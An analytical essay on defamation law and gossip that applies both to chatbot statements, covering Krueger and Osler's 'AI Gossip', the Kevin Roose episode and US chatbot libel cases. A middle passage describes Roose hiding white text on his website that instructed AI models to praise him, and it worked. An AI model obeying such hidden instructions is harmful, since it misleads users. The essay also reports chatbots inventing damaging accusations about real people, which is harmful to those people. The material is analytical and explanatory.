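Until the 1960s, a speaker who made a false and defamatory statement could be liable even after checking it carefully. *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) ended this for claims by public officials, who must now prove actual malice. Actual malice means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and has little to do with spite. The Court later applied the same rule to public figures.

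The U.S. Supreme Court set a separate rule for private people in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). A magazine had published an article about Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer representing a family whose son had been shot by a policeman. Among other errors, the article implied that Gertz had a criminal record, and the editor had made no effort to check. A jury awarded Gertz $50,000, but the lower courts took the money away because the article concerned a public issue and he couldn't prove actual malice.

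The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It reasoned that private people are less able to answer back because they lack a public figure's access to the media. Its more important reason was that public figures have usually sought their position and accepted the scrutiny that comes with it, while a private person "has relinquished no part of his interest" in a good name. States could therefore let private plaintiffs win on a lower standard, as long as the states required some fault. Section 580B of the Restatement sets the minimum at negligence.

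A person can be prominent and still count as private. Gertz was a well-known lawyer who had served on city committees and written books, but the Court treated him as a private figure because he had not tried to influence this particular controversy through the press. Marta Lind is a much easier case, and she would stay private unless she did something like lead a public campaign about the school's finances.

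Negligence means failing to do what a reasonably careful person would have done. New Jersey judges instruct jurors to consider whether the speaker had reasonable grounds for belief, how thoroughly he checked, who received the statement, and how much damage it would do if false. So a neighbour should take more care before telling an employer about a conviction than before telling a friend that Marta Lind is disorganised. But if the subject is one of legitimate public concern, even a private plaintiff in New Jersey must prove actual malice, which is a higher standard than negligence.

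Courts have not settled whether speakers outside the media get the constitutional protections. According to Lewis & Clark's notes, a private figure suing an ordinary speaker over a private matter does not have to prove fault. But *Gail Bierman and Beth Weier v. Scott Weier and Author Solutions, Inc* quotes a Minnesota ruling that protection under the 1964 decision does not depend on being a "media defendant". The draft of the next Restatement treats proof of fault as part of the ordinary common law for both spoken and written statements, so a plaintiff in Marta Lind's position should expect to have to show at least carelessness.

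She may have to show more than that, because section 558 requires the publication to be "unprivileged." Many useful warnings are a kind of gossip, and the law gives some of them a conditional privilege. New Jersey's instructions list statements that protect the lawful interests of the speaker or the hearer, inform people with a common interest, or protect a close relative. One of their examples is a personnel manager who tells a prospective employer about a former employee's fitness for the job.

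A privileged speaker is not liable for a careless mistake. To win, the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, spoke mainly for a purpose other than the one the privilege protects, or spread the statement further than necessary. Spite defeats the privilege only if it was the main motive. A former manager who dislikes Marta Lind but also sincerely wants to warn the employer may keep the privilege.

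### Harm, and when a plaintiff need not prove it

Under the common law, a plaintiff suing for slander normally has to prove a financial loss, unlike one suing for libel, which is defamation in writing or another lasting form. The ALI Adviser's *Why Unify Libel and Slander*, an excerpt from the draft Restatement, lists four exceptions: accusations of serious crime, of unfitness for one's trade or profession, of a "loathsome" disease, and of sexual misconduct. If someone falsely said that Marta Lind neglects her mother, she would have to show that the remark cost her money, because it fits none of these exceptions. She would not have to show this if the remark were that she stole from the school, since that accuses her of a serious crime and of unfitness for her profession.

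*Wilson v. Harvey* (2005), an Ohio appeal in Open Casebook's *Defamation*, shows how demanding the requirement of special damage can be. Students who disliked a neighbour in their dormitory put up 20 to 25 fake personal ads around the campus with his photograph and contact details, presenting him as a gay man looking for a partner. Ohio requires proof of special damage even for written statements if they are defamatory only through interpretation. The court held that a false statement that someone is gay alleges neither a crime nor a disease, so the student had to prove special damage even though he was a private person. He described humiliation, unwanted calls and nine days of commuting from his parents' house, but the court found no loss that resulted from other people thinking less of him. It noted that he had begun a relationship a week after the flyers appeared and had the same grades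 the next semester.

The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a man wrote to the Salvation Army about his former wife, who sat on one of its local boards. The letter led to an investigation, and she testified that colleagues then treated her differently, which was enough to show harm. One letter to an organisation where she served did more provable damage than two dozen flyers that strangers could see.

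When the plaintiff doesn't have to prove harm, a jury can presume it and award money without evidence of any loss. *Gertz* restricted this by limiting plaintiffs who show only negligence to compensation for "actual injury", though the Court defined that broadly enough to include humiliation and mental anguish. The Digital Media Law Project also lists lost wages and benefits if the plaintiff loses a job because of the statement.

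*Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) then removed the restriction for private matters. A credit-reporting agency had told five subscribers that a building company was bankrupt. A 17-year-old working for the agency had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy for the company's. The jury awarded $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court let the award stand without requiring actual malice. The plaintiff was a company, but the reasoning also applies to private individuals, because it depends on the speech being of no public concern. No opinion had the support of a majority of the justices.

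Private gossip therefore gets less constitutional protection than a newspaper article. In some states, a plaintiff like Marta Lind can win without proving actual loss or even falsity. She would have to prove both if the same accusation appeared in a report on a public issue. If gossip seldom reaches court, constitutional protection is not the main reason.

The American Law Institute wants to abolish the special rule for slander. In its draft, the Institute notes that online speech can be both written and spontaneous, and that one word to the wrong person has always been able to do more harm than a pamphlet given to strangers. Its members approved the draft at their 2026 meeting, subject to amendments, and according to the Institute's project page, *Torts*, lawyers may cite it as the Institute's position. State courts still have to decide whether to adopt it. If they do, Marta Lind could sue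 over more kinds of spoken gossip, including the false remark about her mother, provided she could prove the other elements.

England has moved in the opposite direction. Under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, "serious harm" to the claimant's reputation. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), an engineer with no public role sued over newspaper articles that reported his former wife's allegations against him. The UK Supreme Court held that a claimant must show serious harm as a matter of fact, from the statement's actual or likely impact, and cannot rely only on how damaging the words sound. The engineer met this requirement without calling witnesses to say they now thought less of him. The gravity of the allegations, the newspapers' circulation and the likelihood that people who knew him would read the articles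 were enough.

Under the American definition, a statement need only tend to harm a reputation, while an English claimant must show that it did or probably will. English law is easier on claimants in other ways, because the speaker has to prove the statement is true and the claimant generally doesn't have to prove negligence. The requirement to show harm doesn't rule out a claim over a single conversation. In *Dhir v Saddler* (2017), the judge explained that when few people hear a statement, who they are matters more than how many. A false accusation of theft could do Marta Lind serious harm even if the only person who heard it was the employer about to hire her.

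### Why gossip and defamation overlap

A remark can be both gossip and defamation, because the two have separate tests. People often assume it must be one or the other, since they think of gossip as harmless and defamation as illegal.

| | Defamation | Not defamation |
|---|---|---|
| **Gossip** | Over coffee, a neighbour tells the employer that a court convicted Marta Lind of embezzlement. He made it up. | Over coffee, a neighbour tells the employer about her past treatment for alcohol dependence. It is true. |
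| **Not gossip** | At a staff meeting, with Marta Lind in the room, the head teacher falsely announces that she stole from the school. He has checked nothing. | A neighbour tells the employer that she works at the school. |

The accusation at the staff meeting is not gossip, because Marta Lind is there to hear it. She can deny it at once, but it still counts as published because her colleagues heard it. Probably only a small share of gossip is defamatory, since praise, true reports and plain opinions are not.

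### The six answers from a neighbour

The table below treats the six sample answers as if a neighbour had given them to the employer in conversation, in a US state that follows the Restatement and requires negligence. It leaves privilege aside for now.

| What the neighbour tells the employer | Likely result | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|
| A. A court convicted her of embezzlement. | Defamation | Fault: he invented it, so he knew it was false. |
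| B. She had treatment for alcohol dependence. | Not defamation | Falsity: it is true. |
| C. "Colleagues find her evasive." | Probably not defamation | Statement of fact: it contains nothing definite to disprove. |
| D. "Forum posts allege she took money." | Possibly defamation | Fault: did he have reason to doubt the posts? |
| E. She has a criminal conviction. | Probably defamation | Fault: would a careful person have checked which Marta Lind it was? |
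| F. A court ordered her to repay funds. | Not defamation | Falsity: it is true. |

Statement A meets every element of defamation. Marta Lind would not have to prove a financial loss, even though the neighbour only spoke the words, because the statement alleges a serious crime and bears on her work as a bookkeeper.

Statement C could become riskier as the conversation continues. If the employer asks what she is evasive about and the neighbour replies "the missing receipts", he has asserted that receipts are missing. That her colleagues hold this view of her is also, strictly speaking, a claim of fact, and he may have made it up. But a court would still have to decide whether such a vague criticism lowers anyone's reputation.

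The neighbour might defend D by saying that the posts do contain the allegation. This usually fails, because the law generally treats someone who repeats an accusation as if he had made it. That seems reasonable, given how little "allegedly" softened people's judgements in the experiment by Baum and colleagues. A better defence is that he had good grounds to believe the posts, but this would be difficult to show if they were anonymous and he had looked no further.

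In E the conviction is real but belongs to someone else, so the statement is false about the woman the employer is asking about. The credit agency in *Dun & Bradstreet* made the same kind of mistake when it attributed one party's bankruptcy to another. A neighbour who saw only a name in a court list, and knew that the name wasn't rare, would struggle to show that he had been careful.

Privilege could change these results. The employer asked the question and has an obvious interest in a future bookkeeper's honesty, and courts are more willing to protect an answer than a volunteered remark. If the neighbour has the privilege, honest carelessness alone does not make him liable. Her claims on D and E would then probably fail unless he was reckless or mainly wanted to hurt her, and A would be the only one of the six to give her a strong claim.

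### Reasons for the limits

A true statement is safe from a defamation claim, even though it can lose someone a job just as a false one can. Post describes defamation law as protection against false statements that, if true, would mean that other people owed the subject less respect. On this view, a true statement takes away only esteem that its subject had no right to. The argument works well for the court order in F, which an employer choosing a bookkeeper has good reason to want to know about, but badly for B, because having once been treated for an illness is no reason to respect someone less. Truth still protects the neighbour from a defamation claim in both cases, so Marta Lind would have to use privacy law to seek a remedy over B.

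The law protects some false statements for a different reason. If speakers were liable for every honest mistake, they would also keep quiet about things that are true but hard to prove. The Court in *Gertz* feared such self-censorship by the press and accepted that the law must "protect some falsehood in order to protect speech that matters". Justice White objected in dissent that a publisher who circulates a falsehood chose to do so, and that an innocent subject should not bear the resulting harm. His objection is strongest against protecting idle talk, such as the gossip about Marta Lind over coffee, which nobody needed to hear. It is weaker when someone warns an employer, because silence could also hurt someone. The conditional privilege draws roughly this distinction.

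Trials are also expensive relative to the harm most gossip does. In *Jameel v Dow Jones* (2005), an English court stopped a Saudi businessman's claim because only five people in England had read the material, three of them on his own side. The court thought the expense of a trial would be out of all proportion to anything he could gain. He was not a private individual, and the balance of expense against gain is worse for people who are. American plaintiffs usually pay their own lawyers even if they win, and a lawyer who works for a share of the damages has little reason to accept a case worth a few thousand dollars. A lawsuit also puts the accusation into public court documents, where far more people can read it than heard the original gossip. A correction is cheaper, and the Digital Media Law Project notes that some states require plaintiffs to ask for one before they can claim certain kinds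 of damages.

Finally, much unkind talk is too trivial for a court. According to the Restatement's commentary on a related wrong, the deliberate infliction of severe emotional distress, people must put up with a certain amount of rudeness, and there must be "freedom to express an unflattering opinion". The same thinking helps to explain why defamation law ignores vague criticism. This is sensible for most conversations. If a neighbour tells another neighbour that he finds Marta Lind evasive, he does her little harm. If he told the employer, she could lose the job, and in most US states she would still have no claim.

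## Whether a chatbot can gossip

Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler, philosophers at the University of Exeter, argue in *AI Gossip* that a chatbot can gossip, even though it differs from a person who does. The neighbour who tells an employer that colleagues find Marta Lind evasive has presumably met her, or knows someone who has, and decided to mention it, whereas a chatbot that outputs the same sentence has met nobody and has no stake in who gets the job.

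They begin with a deliberately thin definition. Like the narrow definition of human gossip, it requires an absent subject and an evaluation that goes beyond common knowledge. The evaluation usually suggests that the subject broke a moral, legal or social norm, as in their example "I hear Carmen is a nightmare to work with". They add that gossip feels intimate because the speaker seems to be sharing something meant for the hearer.

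Krueger and Osler then argue that a chatbot's answer can meet all these conditions even though chatbots aren't conscious. The user is the hearer, and the person being discussed is normally absent. The answer can include a damaging judgement that is new to the user. Companies also design chatbots to feel like friends, which meets the condition of intimacy. So some of the false text that chatbots produce is gossip and not merely "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

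### The Kevin Roose case

Their main example is the journalist Kevin Roose. On Valentine's Day 2023, Roose, then a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent two hours talking to a chatbot that Microsoft had built into its search engine, Bing. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, he called it the strangest first date of his life. The chatbot, which used the name Sydney, produced fantasies about hacking computers and spreading misinformation, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose described the conversation in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), and the newspaper published the full transcript. Many other outlets wrote about it, and Microsoft soon limited the chatbot to five messages per conversation.

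For months afterwards, readers sent Roose screenshots in which other chatbots seemed hostile to him. One answer from Google's Gemini included the remark that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". Another user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3, which had no connection to Bing, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" According to Roose's account, excerpted in Longreads, the reply went on for paragraphs, accused him of making Sydney feel special and then manipulating it through flattery, sympathy or threats, and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

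In *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (The New York Times, 2024), Roose theorized that developers had scraped the stories about Sydney from the web and fed them into other AI systems, which learned to associate his name with the end of a prominent chatbot. "In other words, they saw me as a threat," he wrote. He said conversations with AI researchers, including some who had worked on Bing, supported the theory.

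Roose also tried to change what chatbots said about him. He contacted Profound, a company that analyses how chatbots respond to brand names, and spoke to researchers who had found that a crafted string of text on a product's page could move the product up a chatbot's recommendations. According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, he added invisible white text to his website telling AI models to portray him favourably, and within days chatbots began praising him. One answer opened with "I love Kevin Roose!" Roose writes on his website that the attempt "worked, sort of."

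Developers don't normally retrain a model within days, so the new text probably reached the chatbots through web search. If a little hidden text could turn hostility into praise, the hostility was not like a grudge. Mark Riedl told Roose in an interview that chatbots are "highly suggestible".

Roose is an awkward example for Krueger and Osler because their definition sets aside celebrity gossip, partly on the grounds that public figures have complicated interests in privacy and exposure. Roose is a newspaper columnist rather than a film star, but he has chosen a public role, and a remark about sensationalism criticizes his published work. The accusation that he manipulates people is closer to ordinary gossip because it concerns his character. Answer C, that colleagues find Marta Lind evasive, fits the definition better than most of the chatbots' output about Roose.

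The case is also a poor guide to how chatbots would come to describe a private person negatively. Roose's name appeared in many articles about one dramatic event, while Marta Lind's appears in a staff list and a newsletter. Any hostile answer about her would more likely come from a forum post, confusion with a namesake or a guess by the chatbot.

### Where the hostility came from

Krueger and Osler believe that the accusations against Roose started with chatbots because, as far as they knew, no human had accused him of manipulating Sydney or of being prone to sensationalism.

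People did make both charges within days of the original column. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz covered it in *AI #1*, a February 2023 roundup of AI news, under the heading "New York Times Reporter Lies and Manipulates Source, Gets the Story". He described Roose as pretending to be interested in Sydney and asking soft questions to rebuild its trust. That is very close to Llama 3's accusation, and he published it more than a year before Meta released the model. The news site Pirate Wires called the framing of Roose's piece dishonest and ended by congratulating him on the clicks, in effect accusing him of sensationalism. The technology newsletter Disconnect said Roose had seemingly hoped the chatbot would "go off the rails".

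This removes the main reason for thinking that Llama 3's accusation came from another chatbot, though it doesn't prove that Llama 3 learned it from Mowshowitz. Roose's own theory doesn't suggest a chatbot source either, because the stories he thinks developers scraped were news stories written by people.

In *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end*, the web developer Bjarnason drew the opposite conclusion from Roose's column. He argued that models reproduce the statistics of what people write, and that the answer showed only that hatred of Roose was the most common response to his name online. This also goes too far, because nobody counted the responses and a single answer drawn at random need not match the most common one. The question probably contributed too, since "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" presupposes that the model has feelings about him and suggests that they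 have changed. The screenshots also don't show how often chatbots were hostile, because readers had little reason to send Roose unremarkable answers.

A chatbot could plausibly pick up gossip from another chatbot's published remarks. In the original conversation, Sydney's output called Roose pushy and manipulative, and the newspaper printed it. Sydney had addressed the remark to Roose himself, so it was an insult and not gossip. But if a later model learned it from the transcript and repeated it to somebody else, it would become gossip. Testing this would mean training two models on the same text, except that only one would get the Sydney transcript, and asking both about Roose. Tian and Rizoiu used a similar comparison to study false documents.

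### Gossip without a motive

Some definitions of gossip depend on the speaker's state of mind. In *Finding Truth Behind Backs and Through Grapevines*, Cuonzo (2026) says that a person who gossips would be reluctant to make the claim in front of its subject and believes that making it will please the speaker, the hearer or both. These conditions exclude some harmless messages. If Karen asks a friend to pass on her apology to Jamie, the friend who does so is talking about an absent person but is not gossiping. Giardini and Wittek's definition and Fabre's also depend on the speaker's state of mind.

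By Cuonzo's definition, a chatbot probably can't gossip. It doesn't expect anyone to enjoy the answer, and it would output the same text if Marta Lind were reading over the employer's shoulder. A chatbot might still qualify if "disinclined" meant a pattern of behaviour that doesn't require feelings. To test this, someone could ask a chatbot the same question as an employer and then as Marta Lind, and see whether it omits the damaging claim when she asks. Even if it did, the reason might only be that the developer had trained it to be polite to users.

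Krueger and Osler accept that chatbots lack the motives behind human gossip, but argue that a similar structure is enough. Their approach is more useful for thinking about harm, because Marta Lind can lose the job just as easily when a caretaker mentions the cash box absent-mindedly as when the caretaker wants her gone. Cuonzo's definition is better for deciding whether to blame the speaker, because it picks out the secrecy that she considers wrong in itself.

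The requirement that the subject of gossip be absent raises a smaller problem. Krueger and Osler concede that Roose could have been sitting beside the person who asked about him and that the chatbot could not have known. They reply that usually only the user is there. A simpler answer is that the subject must be absent, but the speaker doesn't need to know it. If the employer types Marta Lind's name, the answer has a speaker, a hearer and an absent subject. If she types it herself, the same text has only two parties and isn't gossip. The wording alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an answer is gossip.

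### Answers to direct questions

A chatbot usually responds to a request, but a great deal of human gossip also starts with a question. A former colleague who answers "What's she like to work with?" is still gossiping. The question does affect how much of the evaluation comes from the speaker. In UnHerd, the novelist Mary Gaitskill described discussing Roose's column with Bing's chatbot, an exchange in which she did the gossiping. The chatbot summarised the column and called the conversation "interesting and unusual". Gaitskill then told it that some people found Roose creepy, and when it asked why, she explained that they thought he was pushy.

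Krueger and Osler describe the answers about Roose as beginning with common knowledge and straying into evaluation. "Straying" is a little misleading, since a question about how one feels about somebody asks for an evaluation. The word would suit a chatbot that was asked where Marta Lind works and replied with the name of the school, then added that colleagues find her evasive. In the running example, the employer asked whether she is honest with money, which is also a request for an evaluation. The answer can still be gossip even though the employer asked for it.

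### Personalisation and intimacy

Krueger and Osler point to product design to show that chatbots can create intimacy. The chat window looks like a conversation with a friend, and the default tone is cheerful. Some chatbots remember earlier conversations or speak aloud in a lifelike voice. Google lets users build customised versions of Gemini, such as a running coach with whatever personality they prefer. These features encourage trust, and people are more likely to accept gossip from a speaker they trust.

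Krueger and Osler anticipate the objection that anyone who asks about Roose will get the same answer, so no user is hearing anything in confidence. They reply that answers differ between users because companies want the experience to feel personal. But some answers vary without being tailored to anyone, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the researcher Adam Kalai. Memory features do tailor answers, but Krueger and Osler's examples involve remembering things like a preference for bullet points or background about the user's work. Remembering these details is different from confiding in the user about someone like Marta Lind.

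A person who passes on a secret shows trust because the hearer might repeat it and get the speaker into trouble. A chatbot faces no such risk and would give the same claim to the next person who asked. Krueger and Osler could answer that intimacy, in their sense, is something the hearer feels, and that a user may feel it whether or not the chatbot risks anything. That is possible, but their evidence consists of design features and stories of people's attachment to chatbots, and doesn't include measurements of how users react when a chatbot outputs a claim about somebody else.

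The answer also depends on the product. Someone who confides in a companion app every evening might well experience its remarks about a third person as shared secrets, but someone reading an AI Overview is hardly in a private conversation. If gossip requires intimacy, the same sentence about Marta Lind could be gossip in the app but not in the search results, though it would do her the same damage with an employer. That is a good reason to leave intimacy out of the definition.

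### Invented claims and "bullshit"

The model generated the claim of an embezzlement conviction in answer A, and no one had alleged it before. It can still be gossip, because people invent gossip too.

It does make the gossip less valuable as evidence. Cuonzo argues that gossip is often better founded than rumour, because a gossiper may have seen the behaviour herself. Someone who passes on a rumour lacks direct evidence but signals this with a phrase such as "I heard that". Answer A has no witness and no such phrase, so it is as weak as a rumour but doesn't warn the reader. Answer D is more honest about this, since "Forum posts allege" is the kind of disclaimer Cuonzo has in mind.

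Other philosophers would describe answer A as bullshit. Krueger and Osler agree and treat AI gossip as one variety of bullshit. They cite Hicks and colleagues, who argue that "hallucination" makes an error sound like a fault in the model's perception, whereas "bullshit" draws attention to how designers built the model. On this view, a chatbot bullshits even when it is right, because it generates text with no concern for truth.

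"Bullshit" describes how a speaker relates to the truth, while "gossip" describes whom a statement concerns and who hears it. A chatbot's advice to eat rocks is bullshit, and on this view so is its correct statement that Marta Lind works at the school, but neither is gossip. The invented conviction is both bullshit and gossip, so Krueger and Osler are right that "gossip" adds something that "bullshit" leaves out.

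Krueger and Osler write that chatbots can't lie because they have no intentions, but the same reasoning should count against calling their claims "bullshit", since Frankfurt's bullshitter wants to create an impression and hides his indifference to the facts. Defining bullshit only as a lack of concern for truth would be too broad, because even a thermostat lacks that concern. The word describes a confident guess about Marta Lind quite well, but it doesn't fit a refusal to guess, and some chatbots do behave differently depending on whether they have information. The model that Anthropic examined had a circuit for declining questions about unfamiliar names, although the circuit sometimes failed.

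### What the label is for

Krueger and Osler argue that calling these answers gossip is worthwhile if the label identifies a distinct kind of harm. Gossip damages its subject's social life, online and offline, whereas bad advice from a chatbot first harms the user who believes it. They call the damage from gossip "technosocial harm". A critic might say that the answers are only gossip-like and that "bad-mouthing" or "slander" would describe them well enough. Krueger and Osler respond that gossip has unclear boundaries among humans too and that they are not trying to find a natural category.

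The distinction is sound. If the employer rejects Marta Lind because of answer A, the employer misses out on a good bookkeeper, while Lind misses out on a job and never sees the answer that led to her rejection. But this reply relies only on the answer being about someone outside the conversation. It would work equally well if the answer were neither intimate nor new and had no motive behind it, and "harm to third parties" would be just as accurate a description.

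The label may also have a practical use. Krueger and Osler hope that people who think of such answers as gossip will be more careful with them. The Dutch diary study gives some reason for doubt, since its participants rated the gossip they had heard as almost certainly true. Another drawback is that the word suggests a speaker with feelings about the subject. Krueger and Osler repeatedly deny that chatbots have feelings, but they also title a section "The bots hate Kevin" and write of the bots' annoyance spreading from one to the next. Readers could easily conclude that the bots held a grudge, an idea that Roose's hidden text did much to discredit.

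### Gossip between bots

Krueger and Osler call gossip between chatbots "feral" and consider it more dangerous than gossip to users. Human gossip has to be believable, because someone who hears an outrageous claim about a colleague may reject it and trust the speaker less afterwards. They argue that bots lack this check, so a claim can become more exaggerated as it passes from one to another without any person noticing. The University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame* warns that such gossip is likely to become more frequent.

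Intimacy is also a problem for the claim that bots gossip with one another. Krueger and Osler admit that bots have no interest in bonding with each other, and answer that gossip between bots need not be identical to gossip with users. But if gossip must feel intimate to the hearer, bots can't gossip among themselves at all, and if it doesn't have to, the long argument about personalisation was unnecessary.

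The comparison also overrates humans, since an employer who has never met Marta Lind can't object that "even she wouldn't do that". A language model isn't obviously biased towards outrageous claims, because it generates text that is probable given what came before.

Several research groups have studied gossip among AI agents, programs in which a language model acts with some independence. In some of these experiments, gossip is part of the design. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) instructs each agent to assess how satisfied it is after dealing with another agent. The agent then outputs yes or no to gossiping and, if yes, picks a listener using its record of relationships and reputations. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes a system in which self-interested agents exchange open-ended judgements of one another instead of numerical ratings. Such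 systems help researchers study cooperation, but they can't show whether agents would gossip without being set up to.

Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026), in *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, looked for gossip among AI agents that nobody had designed to gossip. They compared Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents hold the accounts, with PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board used by people. The Moltbook data covered the site's first seven weeks, from January to March 2026, and the PTT data ran from 2004 to 2024. They used a language model to classify 1,500 random posts from each site, counting any evaluation of a specific absent person or agent as gossip. This definition is broader than the narrow one because it includes claims that are common knowledge.

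| | PTT (people) | Moltbook (AI agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts containing gossip | 35.4% | 2.5% |
| The same, without human celebrities as subjects | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| The same, also leaving out automated token posts | – | 5.3% |
| Gossip threads with a usable reply in which anyone challenged the judgement | 65.1% | 21.3% |
| Threads that stayed unchallenged after a first agreeing reply | 44.7% | 83.6% |

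Agents therefore gossiped much less than people, by a factor of 2.6 to 6 depending on whether the automated posts that made up over half of the Moltbook sample are counted. When agents did gossip, other agents seldom disagreed, and they did so less often than people. Agent threads were shorter, which leaves less room for an objection, but the gap remained among threads with at least three usable replies. Of those, 27.8% of agent threads contained a challenge, compared with 65.5% of human threads.

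The low rate of disagreement is the best evidence so far for the "feral" description, but other results from Hua and colleagues count against it. Agents writing about other agents supported their judgements with a quotation, log, screenshot or similar document in 36.8% of cases, compared with 8.7% for people writing about partners, friends and colleagues. Hearsay alone supported at most 1% of cases on either site. The researchers recorded how a post presented its source, but not whether the source was genuine. They also warn that nearly all the human cases came from a board about relationships, where people naturally write about what they saw themselves. The study did not follow claims across threads to see whether they grew.

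The agent samples are small. Only 37 of the random Moltbook posts contained gossip, and the 21.3% figure is based on 61 threads. Nearly half of the coded Moltbook replies were spam, advertisements, deleted comments or otherwise off topic. The sites also differ in language and age. The model that judged the posts may belong to the same family as some of the models that wrote them. Its judgments agreed only moderately with those of one of the two people who checked its work, though the two people also agreed only moderately with each other. After corrections for coding errors, human threads were still between 1.5 and 3.6 times as likely as agent threads to contain a challenge.

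About 65% of the gossip concerned other agents, and 22%, or roughly eight posts, concerned an agent's own human operator. Krueger and Osler imagine a user who feels betrayed on learning that a companion chatbot has gossiped about them, and these eight posts are the study's closest examples. But they don't show that agents spread claims about someone like Marta Lind, who has no agent and has never used the site.

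### The six answers as gossip

The table applies the narrow definition of gossip to the six answers and sets the legal result for a neighbour beside it.

| Answer | Gossip from the chatbot? | Defamation from a neighbour? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Invented embezzlement conviction | Yes | Yes |
| B. Past treatment for alcohol dependence | Yes | No |
| C. "Colleagues find her evasive." | Yes | Probably not |
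| D. "Forum posts allege she took money." | Yes, and it passes on a rumour | Possibly |
| E. A namesake's conviction | Yes | Probably |
| F. Recent court order to repay funds | Yes, but a borderline case | No |

The two gradings differ most clearly on B and C. Answer B is true, which affects only the legal grading. Answer C, a vague complaint about what someone is like at work, is the most typical gossip of the six, but that vagueness also makes it hard to sue over.

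Answer E is gossip about the woman the employer has in mind, although the fact behind it concerns somebody else. Answer F is borderline because a court order is a public record, but few people read court records and the employer hadn't heard about this one, so the answer still goes beyond common knowledge. A dry summary with a link to the record would resemble a formal reference more than gossip, and it would fail Krueger and Osler's intimacy condition. None of the six answers would count as gossip under Cuonzo's definition, because the chatbot is not keeping anything from Marta Lind.

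All six answers qualify as gossip, so the label doesn't help the employer decide which to believe. The legal grading separates them by whether the claim is true, whether anyone could disprove it and how careful the speaker was. Care is the hardest of these to apply to a chatbot. The results for A, D and E depended on what the neighbour knew or should have checked, and a chatbot doesn't know or neglect things in the way a neighbour does.

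## How courts apply the tests of defamation to chatbot statements

American judges have started to rule on defamation claims over chatbot statements, though so far for plaintiffs who are at least partly public. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for the company in *Walters v. OpenAI*, brought by a radio host. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware court let *Starbuck v. Google*, brought by a political activist, go ahead. On 14 September 2026, a federal court in Illinois allowed most of *Keene v. Google*, brought by an author whose memoir became a television series.

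The three cases had reached different stages. The Delaware and Illinois judges were deciding motions to dismiss, so they assumed the plaintiff's allegations were true and asked whether those allegations would amount to defamation. The Georgia judge relied on evidence both sides had gathered and granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial.

### Whether a chatbot's answer states a fact

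In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, the summary was accurate. He then opened a new chat and gave only a web address. This version of ChatGPT had no internet access, as its first reply stated, but after more queries it generated false information about the case, according to the ABA Journal. In this false account, the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. The accusation was invented, much like the conviction in answer A.

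Riehl was unusually hard to mislead. He sat on the foundation's board and had been friends with Walters for more than ten years, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). He had seen a press release about the lawsuit and had a copy of the complaint. He had used ChatGPT for months and had known it to give "flat-out fictional" answers. A line under the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and he had twice accepted terms of use with a similar warning. He established that the accusation was false in about an hour and a half and never published it.

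The law firm Haynes Boone sets out the three independent reasons Judge Tracie Cason gave for ruling against Walters. The first was that the answer did not communicate a defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as stating "actual facts", and Riehl himself had not believed it.

This ruling's importance depends on how much the court relied on the warnings. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind have no future. According to a commentary from the think tank AEI, the ruling has a benefit because it rewards companies for being open about their products' faults. But a company could also earn that reward by adding a one-sentence warning to the screen without changing the chatbot's answers.

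The narrower reading is more convincing. Cason's conclusion was about a user "like Riehl", who had seen the warnings and had received invented answers before. An employer who asks about Marta Lind has never met her and has no legal complaint to check the answer against. If the answer is that a court convicted her of embezzlement, the employer knows nothing that would make it obviously wrong.

### What readers do with warnings

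Google has tried to extend the Georgia reasoning to ordinary searches. James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, worked as a prison informant for the FBI in exchange for a pardon, and later had his conviction expunged. He alleges that in May and June 2025, searches for things like his net worth returned AI Overviews saying he was serving a life sentence. The overviews cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain this claim. The model may have confused Keene with the suspected murderer he had informed on, which would make the error similar to answer E.

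Google argued that ordinary users would not take its overviews as fact because disclaimers came with them, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Google* (2026). Judge Thomas Durkin did not accept this argument at the first stage of the case because the two sides disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared, according to his opinion, quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). Keene's lawyer had seen none in test searches.

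Durkin also thought Riehl's situation was different. Riehl had asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work and received several signs that something was wrong, while somebody who types a name into Google wants facts. Google argued that users could check the overview against the linked article, but Durkin thought many would have no reason to, since a citation suggests that the overview summarises verifiable facts. He let Keene proceed on three of the four overviews and dropped the one stating that Keene had been convicted of drug trafficking, which is close to the truth.

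Durkin cited no data on how people use search results, but the available data supports him. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and published the results as *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. People clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Not clicking doesn't prove that they believed the summary, and most searches have lower stakes than hiring a bookkeeper. Still, if readers can discover that an accusation is false only by opening the source, few of them will.

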